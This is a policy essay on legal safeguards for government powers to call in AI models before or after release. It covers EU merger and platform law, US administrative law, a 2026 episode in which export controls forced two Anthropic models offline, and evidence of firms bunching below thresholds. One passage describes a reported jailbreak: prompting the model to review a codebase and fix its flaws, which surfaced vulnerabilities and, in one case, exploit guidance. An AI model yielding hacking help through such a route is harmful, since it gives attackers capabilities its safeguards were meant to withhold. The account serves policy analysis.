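A dispute over the online fashion shop Zalando suggests how much doubt EU judges will tolerate. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, counting more than 83 million users. Zalando argued that it was a platform only for goods sold by outside sellers, and used the value of those sales to estimate that it had about 30 million such users.

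The General Court dismissed Zalando's case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all. Zalando also complained that the Commission never adopted the detailed counting rules the Act provides for. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the lack of these rules did not breach legal certainty, because rules need not remove all doubt and the provider is responsible for choosing a reliable method.

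Zalando has appealed, arguing in part that the ruling undermined legal certainty (MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026)). Baldari's *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the General Court also upheld the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard among the issues in that case.

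Zalando was unsure how to count its users, but it knew that the limit was 45 million. A developer facing the AI call-in power would have no such number. The stricter language in the Illumina ruling, that firms must easily be able to tell whether a deal needs review, concerned thresholds for compulsory notification. The call-in power would probably survive a legal challenge if the law listed the dangers that could trigger it, set a time limit and stated what a developer must do after a call-in. If the law relied only on the phrase "a serious danger to the public", the power would be vulnerable to challenge.

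### Notice, reasons and authority in American law

American law has no single equivalent, so a developer would rely on several separate rules. The first is fair notice, which bars the government from punishing people under a rule that did not tell them what it prohibited. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside indecency rulings against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts.

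The AI power would pass this test fairly easily if a developer's duties began when it received a call-in order, because the order gives notice. A fine for releasing a model that the developer should have recognised as dangerous would be much easier to challenge.

American agencies must also give reasons that fit the evidence and their own guidance. In the MetLife case, a court ruled against the stability council for failing to do so. If the AI authority called in one model and left a similar one alone, it would have to explain why. But courts usually hear challenges only to an agency's final decisions. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that a Federal Trade Commission complaint against an oil company was not a final decision. A developer might therefore have to go through the whole review before it could sue, unless the call-in order also stopped the release.

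Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for model releases. They consider due-process objections negligible, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. For example, a statute could allow a developer to release a model 30 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency has called the model in for review.

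Vague wording has been riskier for agencies since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but now they decide the meaning themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a dispute over the phrase "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that it covered motors of up to 3 horsepower, while manufacturers argued that anything over 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because it was reasonable. Today a court would probably choose whichever reading it thought closer to the statute. An AI authority that interpreted "serious danger" to include mass unemployment would face a similar challenge.

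Congress can reduce that risk by expressly authorising the agency to define the term. But if it authorises the agency only to update a compute figure, the agency may be unable to consider anything else when training methods change. Very broad wording is also a problem, because Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court kept it in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also expects clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance, and a power to stop the release of leading AI models could well qualify. It seems safest for Congress to list the dangers and expressly authorise the agency to add to the list.

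### The European authorities' list of safeguards

On 23 June 2026 the European Competition Network (2026), which brings together the Commission and the EU's national competition authorities, published a joint statement on call-in powers for mergers. It recommends:

- limiting the power to mergers that no other national threshold covers and that, at first sight, could materially harm competition
- considering extra conditions, such as a link with the country or a minimum turnover, deal value or market share
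- setting a period in advance after which the authority can no longer call in a merger
- considering informal guidance, voluntary notification and consultations, so that firms can judge their own risk
- adapting internal procedures to avoid unnecessary work for firms and authorities.

The list does not include written reasons or a right of appeal, perhaps because European law already provides for both. An AI law that creates a new authority should set them out.

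Clifford Chance's *ECN issues Joint Statement on the implementation of merger call-in mechanisms* criticises the European Competition Network (ECN) for leaving the most important details open. The ECN's statement does not define "material" harm or suggest how long the call-in period should be. The statement does not bind legislatures, so a buyer active in several countries will still face different tests, deadlines and procedures. Clifford Chance thinks the resulting uncertainty may outweigh the benefits of better enforcement.

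The network's evidence is also thin. Two of the five cases it cites ended in prohibitions, two in clearance with conditions and one in an abandoned deal. All five look like successes, and the network gives no figure for call-ins that authorities closed without finding a problem.

Fragmentation would be worse for AI than for mergers, because a merger of two local firms may concern only one country, while a developer usually offers a hosted model in many countries on the same day. If twenty authorities could each call in the model under a different test, a reply from one of them would give the developer little assurance.

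### What each safeguard costs the authority

A stated test is useful to developers only if it is specific. President Biden's revoked executive order listed three examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers could test for all three before release. But an authority limited to that list could not call in a model that was dangerous in some other way. Adding "or any comparable danger" would cover such models but bring back some uncertainty, so the law might require a minister's approval for call-ins on that ground.

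The strength of evidence required for a call-in matters as much as the list of grounds for one. *Predictably Uncertain* (Connolly, Kane and colleagues, 2025), a survey of European powers to call in mergers, describes two extremes. Iceland's authority must see a high probability that a merger will significantly distort competition, whereas Hungary's can act if it is "not obvious" that a merger is harmless. Iceland's test protects firms better, but an AI authority that had to meet it before starting a review would need much of the evidence that the review is supposed to produce.

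A minimum size gives small developers complete certainty but misses small dangerous models. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall below a floor of 10^23 FLOP in a little over two and a half years. The floor could be lower in the most sensitive fields. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold.

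Deadlines force an authority to look for cases early and drop those it finds late, but they may protect firms less than they appear to. Denmark's authority has 15 working days to call in a merger, but the period starts only once it has enough information to assess the risk. Connolly and colleagues conclude that a company wanting certainty would, in practice, have to submit a normal notification. An AI law should therefore list the documents that start the period, such as a description of the model and the results of specified tests.

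Guidance takes staff time to write, and courts may require the authority to follow it. Most of the authorities in Connolly and colleagues' survey had published no guidance. An American agency could instead adopt a formal rule, which would bind it more firmly, but consulting the public usually takes several months to several years. For AI, informal guidance that the authority revises every few months seems better, provided that each revision applies only to models released afterwards.

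An advance ruling answers one developer's question about one model. The authority has to deal with many harmless cases and may be bound by a wrong answer. Denmark's authority expects to call in one or two mergers a year, but according to the survey, it will probably discuss far more than that. A modest fee and a requirement to submit test results would discourage idle requests.

A safe harbour protects every developer that meets its conditions, without an individual ruling. One could be modelled on American chemicals law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already made in the country, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs prior clearance. An AI authority could similarly list models whose risks it understands and promise not to call in a new model that is no more capable than a listed one on specified tests. This would exempt most small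 models, and more would qualify as the list grew. The authority would be unable to call in an exempt model if somebody found a new and dangerous use for a familiar level of ability, so it should be able to remove models from the list, with effect from then on.

Written reasons slow the authority down and give the developer material for a lawsuit. They may also reveal secret intelligence. If so, the developer could receive a summary and a judge could see the full version. Appeals carry a similar risk of delay, and ordinary courts are too slow to help most developers. Zalando waited more than 28 months after its designation for the General Court's judgment. A specialist tribunal could decide within two weeks whether to suspend a call-in order, but the authority would need its evidence ready on the day it issued the order.

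### Does uncertain review deter investment?

Lawyers who advise on mergers often warn about the economic effects of call-in powers. Connolly and colleagues write that these powers "could slow M&A activity and economic growth". In *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*, CMS predicts significant legal uncertainty for investors in innovative or highly concentrated markets, because checking the thresholds will no longer be enough. These are informed opinions from people who see deals being negotiated, but neither firm measures the effect.

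The evidence about policy uncertainty in general is better. *Does policy uncertainty affect mergers and acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2018) found that American companies make fewer acquisitions when uncertainty about government policy is high. The paper's measure of uncertainty also reflects doubts about taxes and public spending, so it can't isolate the effect of one authority's power to open a review.

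At least one case suggests that unpredictable regulation can lead an AI developer to withhold a product from a large market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a forthcoming Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. However, Meta's main dispute with regulators was about training on personal data, and a company that wants looser rules has an interest in blaming them.

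Call-in powers therefore plausibly have this effect, but its size is unknown. If the EU countries now considering such powers adopt them at different times, economists could compare the number of small acquisitions before and after adoption in countries with and without the power. Even a clear fall would need careful interpretation, because some of the missing deals would be harmful ones that the law was meant to deter.

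### When a developer would ask for clearance

A developer that can ask for clearance before release will compare the cost of asking with the risk of a call-in later. Let C be the cost of asking, including delay, and W the cost of withdrawing a released model. Let p be the chance of a call-in if the developer doesn't ask, and s the share of that risk that clearance removes. Assume that every call-in forces a withdrawal. Asking is worthwhile if

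C < s × p × W

and the developer is indifferent when

p = C / (s × W)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking costs $3 million, withdrawal costs $150 million and clearance removes the whole risk. The developer is then indifferent at a probability of 2 per cent. Changing the rules changes that figure:

| Rule | C | s | W | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour, no deadline | $3m | 1 | $150m | 2% |
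| Clearance that removes half the risk | $3m | 0.5 | $150m | 4% |
| Full safe harbour with a faster reply | $1m | 1 | $150m | 0.7% |
| Full safe harbour, call-in only within six months | $3m | 1 | $100m | 3% |

Developers have less reason to ask for clearance if it gives only a partial safe harbour, and nobody would pay for clearance that gave no protection. The deadline raises the figure because a model has fewer customers in its first six months and costs less to withdraw.

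A deadline also reduces the risk of a call-in. If the chance is 0.2 per cent each month, it adds up to about 4.7 per cent over a model's two-year life but only 1.2 per cent over six months. The developer would file voluntarily if there were no deadline, because 4.7 per cent is above the 2 per cent threshold for filing, but not if there were one, because 1.2 per cent is below the 3 per cent threshold that would then apply. The developer saves $3 million, and the authority loses a filing that might have given it useful information.

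Guidance works by helping developers see which of them are at risk. Suppose developers release 40 models and the authority will call in two. If nobody knows which, each model has a 5 per cent chance of being called in, and under the full safe harbour with no deadline all 40 developers ask, at a total cost of $120 million. Suppose instead that guidance identifies ten models that each have an 18 per cent chance, leaving the other 30 with about 0.7 per cent each. Only the developers of those ten ask, at a total cost of $30 million. The other 30 developers bear combined expected withdrawal costs of about $30 million, so guidance halves the total to about $60 million.

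The assumption that every call-in forces a withdrawal is severe. If only a third of call-ins did, and the other reviews cost the developer nothing, the basic figure would rise from 2 to 6 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the harm a model could do to other people. A developer that uses a dangerous model only internally may expect nobody to notice it, and would then have little reason to ask, even if the danger were great.

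### The case for leaving some things vague

Precise criteria make it easier for developers to avoid review. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If guidance promised not to call in models that scored below 60 per cent on a hacking test, a developer could train a model to score 59 per cent without making it much worse at hacking.

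Precise thresholds also go out of date quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

Publishing capability tests also creates a security problem. A detailed test of biological knowledge would show readers which steps in making a pathogen the government considers difficult and important. An attacker could use it as a study guide, and a foreign government could learn what the authority had failed to consider.

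These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to keep the criteria secret. The authority could announce that it will consider calling in any model that lets a biology graduate complete dangerous laboratory work they could not complete alone. It could then run sealed tests and give the developer only the overall result. The developer would have to trust the marking, so an independent auditor with security clearance should be able to check it.

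Occasionally, even the category of danger may be too sensitive to publish. The authority could keep a short confidential list of these categories and show it to a court or a legislative committee. A developer called in under that list would have had no warning, so the law should require it to comply with the call-in order but not fine it for anything it did before the order.

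## The United States in 2026: calling in models without a statute

No federal statute in the United States lets an authority call in an AI model, but in June 2026 the government did much the same thing with export controls, which limit what Americans may send abroad. It used them to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order under which reviews of frontier models would be voluntary.

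| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 23 June | A customer sues |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining restrictions |
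| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary review framework |

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

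The United States designates models using a threshold that developers can't see. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, much like seeking an advance ruling, but otherwise they have to guess. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Public release comes after the partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long that access lasts, so the public could get a model much more than 30 days after the government does. Press accounts tend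 to leave out the partner stage and describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, but the order doesn't require them to do anything once the NSA has designated a model. Section 3(c) adds that section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Agencies therefore can't treat the order as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement ten days later without breaching the order's wording.

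### The letter of 12 June

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic had restricted who could use it. Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards against this kind of use. Anthropic tested it with the government before release and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

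On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export regulations normally list the items and destinations that need a licence. Commerce uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing public restrictions. The letters resemble a call-in because officials pick out one firm after seeing what it is doing.

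The letter to Anthropic was far broader than usual. It covered exports of the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied even to foreign citizens inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export", so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access.

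Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence, by notifying a company, when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

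Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. The company disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had prompted the letter. Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, adds that in one case the model also showed how a flaw could be exploited. Mayer Brown cites public reports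 that the jailbreak gave access to much greater abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 matters more than the number of flaws, because withdrawing Fable would barely hinder attackers if they could get the same help from another public model. Withdrawal might prevent serious attacks if the jailbreak could release abilities close to those of Mythos. The public evidence doesn't show which was the case.

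### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed.

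Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, namely American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, whereas almost anyone could use Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining requirement on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also agreed to search for weaknesses in its own security, report malicious use to the government and plan later launches with officials, according to Steptoe. GovConWire lists access before release among the company's commitments.

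Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If true, this weakens the case for withdrawing the model, though strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on its servers. The legality of Lutnick's letter depends largely on whether sending that answer counts as exporting the model.

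Past practice suggests that export controls do not cover remote access to software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of software as outside the controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which implies that its sponsors think BIS lacks that authority now.

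Treating the model as controlled technology is also difficult. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item. The earlier AI Diffusion Framework had covered models' weights, which a developer can send abroad as a file. The military-intelligence provision raises a separate problem because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls that breadth unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

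Commerce could reply that its old opinions concerned ordinary software, and that a model that writes working attack code for a user abroad is providing something closer to the technical information that export law has long controlled. But this argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than controls on every answer. The critics' reading of the text seems better, and since *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept the department's interpretation. Judges may still be reluctant to overrule the government on national security.

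Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the directive on 23 June. It depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an order suspending it in the meantime. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

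Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to a July notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, titled *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on whether hosted access is an export, so Commerce could send a similar letter again, and the developer would face the same uncertainty.

A future challenger might rely on freedom of speech instead. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argues that the most important legal questions about AI now concern the First Amendment. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes Ball asking who outside the laboratories could bring such a case. A broad First Amendment victory could also endanger much milder AI laws, including the kind Ball supports.

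### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any publicly known order. After showing the government what the models could do, it released them on 26 June to what it called a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI described this as a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks.

Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says the government approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. Either way, the release resembled the procedure in Trump's order, which the agencies still had more than a month to finish designing.

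As far as is publicly known, OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. However, it decided two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. A request also gives a developer nothing to appeal, and outsiders may never learn what would have happened if the developer had refused.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

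The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records on the AI testing framework. In mid-September, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". Later that autumn, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) adds that the office withheld all 30 of its records, citing national security. The latest reports available going into December were from early November and described the framework as still unpublished.

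Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* accepts the security case for keeping the test questions in the NSA's benchmark secret. That case does not extend to the rest of the framework. Without helping an attacker, the government could publish how long a review takes, which office handles it and how a developer can dispute a result.

### Licensing without rules, or the only tool to hand

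The government's case is that waiting was dangerous. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China or Russia could obtain the models' hacking abilities, and they had just learned of a way around the safeguards of a product already on sale. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also accused the company of responding recklessly and being unwilling to address the problem. If officials believed that, they had reason to doubt that a request alone would get the model fixed quickly.

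Critics argued that the government had created a licensing system it would not acknowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, made this argument four days after the letter. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cited the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. By October the dispute had moved to the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also called the system de facto licensing, and asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

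The label fits the leading laboratories fairly well. The law doesn't require them to have a licence, but they now have strong reasons to get officials' agreement before a launch. Whether the label fits other developers is unknown, because "is informed" letters are private and more may have been sent.

Some who objected to the June letter, including Anthropic, still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments. Anthropic said this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security argues that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives. This persuasively explains the choice of export law, but not why the directive had to reach Canadian programmers or Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

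Mayer Brown suggests a more regular route within existing law. Once officials identified the technical features that worried them, BIS could publish a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items. All developers would know which features make a model subject to the control. The department would still have to show that the law covers hosted access.

### Speed and notice

Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release. A procedure that required public consultation first would have been useless if the threat was real, so speed was the episode's main strength. A simple test shows when officials should suspend a model before they are sure of the danger:

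q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, L is the expected harm per day if it does, and c is the daily cost of suspension. If L were $500 million and c were $10 million (both invented numbers), suspension would be worthwhile when q is above 2 per cent. Officials might reasonably estimate q at 10 per cent at first, then lower it to below 1 per cent after a few days of tests on rival models. They should then restore access.

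The reasoning that justifies acting on thin evidence therefore also requires officials to keep testing that evidence. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", with no date for a decision. It lasted 18 days, or 30 per cent of the recent 60-day gap between OpenAI's releases. A call-in law can avoid leaving the duration open by setting deadlines, as Britain's does for investment reviews.

Anthropic had little warning. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted Anthropic on the day of the letter, and the written order took effect immediately. Any call-in power can surprise a developer, especially when somebody discovers a new danger after release. But this order made the surprise worse because it depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check quickly. Officials could have let verified critical-infrastructure organisations use Mythos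 5 from the start, as they did two weeks later, while requiring Anthropic to suspend public access to Fable 5.

The government's earlier approval of Fable 5 lasted only three days. A new jailbreak is a sensible reason to reopen an approval, but developers will have less incentive to submit models early if approvals can end that quickly. A statute could let officials reopen an approval only when they identify new evidence.

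### Consistency, reasons and appeal

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, what evidence supported the finding of risk, and who could decide to restore access. The questions are hard to answer from public information, since Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a request.

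The different treatment might have been justified, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and appears to have cooperated. But it followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its models, which led some observers to suspect that the government was targeting the company. There is no public proof of that. An authority that calls in models case by case will always face such suspicions, but published criteria would let outsiders compare its decisions. Anthropic could have offered its comparison with GPT-5.5 as a formal defence under the safe harbour for models no more capable than those already on a list.

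Lutnick gave a legal basis and named the users he feared, but according to Anthropic, the letter included no specific details of the security concern, and the government gave its evidence only verbally. The members of Congress offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary, so some scrutiny was possible even if the details had to stay secret. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The members had asked about a process in the 2018 Act that includes interagency consultation and public notice. Even if the department could lawfully skip that process in an emergency, a review by other agencies during the following week would have provided a check on the decision.

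Challenging the restrictions in court would have been difficult even if they had lasted longer. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside poorly reasoned agency decisions. A challenger therefore usually has to show that the department lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution. Trump's order creates no enforceable rights either, so a developer could not sue solely because the government broke the order's promise of a voluntary process.

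These limits come from using export law, and a dedicated statute could provide a better appeal process. It could also make an emergency suspension lapse after ten days unless the authority gave the developer written reasons, with any secret evidence going to a judge. Under that rule, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to give written reasons by 22 June, the day before Legion sued, or let the suspension lapse.

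## Preventing firms from staying just outside the trigger

Anthropic could not have avoided the June letter by training a smaller model, because the letter was not triggered by a published threshold. Firms can plan around a published threshold. AI thresholds are too new to provide much data on how developers respond, but economists have measured how banks and merging companies respond to the thresholds that apply to them.

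### American mergers after 2001

In 2001 the United States raised the deal value above which companies must notify a merger from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to find out what companies do once nobody checks their smaller deals. Wollmann compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to notify. Within each group, he also compared mergers of companies in the same industry, which have most to fear from a competition review, with all other mergers. The effect of the exemption is then

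(H₁ − N₁) − (H₂ − N₂)

H is the growth in same-industry mergers after 2001, and N is the growth in other mergers. The subscript 1 marks newly exempt deals, and the subscript 2 marks deals that still needed notification. A boom or recession that affected every kind of merger equally would cancel out.

Total notifications fell by 70 per cent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that the exemption led to 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. Over ten years, the companies bought in those mergers had sales of about $50 billion.

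Most of the buyers probably went ahead with mergers that the prospect of a review would once have deterred, without disguising anything. Raising an AI threshold could similarly change what developers build as well as what they report.

As Stapp (2019) points out in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, the study does not show that the extra mergers did harm. Its industry categories are often far wider than the markets in which companies compete. Authorities also blocked so few mergers (13 a year before the change and 9 after) that the figures are weak evidence about enforcement. The evidence of harm is stronger for kidney dialysis, where markets are local. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at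 a cost of $10 million.

### How economists detect bunching

Bunching is an excess of cases just below a line. To find it, a researcher sorts cases into narrow bands by size, fits a smooth curve to the bands away from the line, and uses the curve to predict how many cases should fall just below it:

excess = (observed − expected) / expected

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found 28 to 45 per cent more deals than expected just below the American merger threshold between 2001 and 2019. They found no excess at deal values further from the threshold, in industries that are always exempt, or at the following year's threshold. Deals just below the threshold were also more likely to include earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the target performs. Earnouts leave room to assign a lower value to the deal when it is made.

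Kepler and colleagues also cite a study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, which compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products to those that did not. In a given year, 13.4 per cent of the overlapping projects moved forward in development, against 17.5 per cent of the others. Deals bunched below the notification threshold only when the projects overlapped. Just below the threshold, 1.8 per cent of acquired projects eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent just above it. The researchers found no comparable gap around an arbitrary lower deal value. They estimate that buyers made 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the industry's acquisitions to shut down a future competitor.

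Bunching can't identify the individual firms that avoided review. With a 40 per cent excess, 100 of every 140 deals just below the threshold would normally be there, and the count can't distinguish them from the other 40. An authority that fined every firm just below the threshold would mostly punish firms that had not avoided review.

Round numbers also complicate the evidence. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than 10 in any nearby $100,000 band, because negotiators like round prices. The American threshold has risen most years since 2005, so it is no longer a round number, which makes the later evidence easier to trust.

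Harmful mergers can escape review even where deals do not bunch just below the reporting threshold. Kepler and colleagues note that Wollmann found no bunching in dialysis, the industry with the best evidence of harmful exempt mergers. Most of those deals may have been small enough to be exempt without any adjustment.

### Banks that shrink for the count

The largest banks must hold extra capital according to a score that regulators calculate mainly from year-end figures. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, covers 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks just below a scoring boundary, which gain most from temporarily lowering their score, with banks above a boundary or far from one. The two groups behaved alike until the capital requirements took effect in 2016. After that, the banks just below a boundary cut their derivatives more at year-end than the other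 banks did.

Naylor and colleagues attribute to the scoring system year-end cuts of about €30 trillion in the face value of contracts, or 3 to 5 per cent of the world total. The money at risk is far smaller. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam) found that the most important banks cut their year-end exposures about twice as strongly as other banks and then rebuilt them. According to *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik), the cuts can be large enough to lower a bank's capital requirement or keep it off the list. The Financial Services Forum, the banks' trade body, disputes the strength of this evidence in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*.

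In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures. If a bank holds €100 billion of an asset at the end of each of the first three quarters and €80 billion at the end of the fourth, the year-end figure is €80 billion and the quarterly average is €95 billion. AI laws that use annual revenue or research spending already cover a whole year, but a developer could still delay a payment or a sale until January to stay below a threshold. A two-year average would make such delays less useful.

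Bunching also indicates how much firms dislike a rule. In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao inferred the cost of American bank regulation from how many banks stayed just below its size thresholds. They found substantial costs, though lower than the banks' own estimates. An AI developer might redesign a training run to avoid a 90-day standstill, but would be unlikely to do so to avoid a form that costs $200,000.

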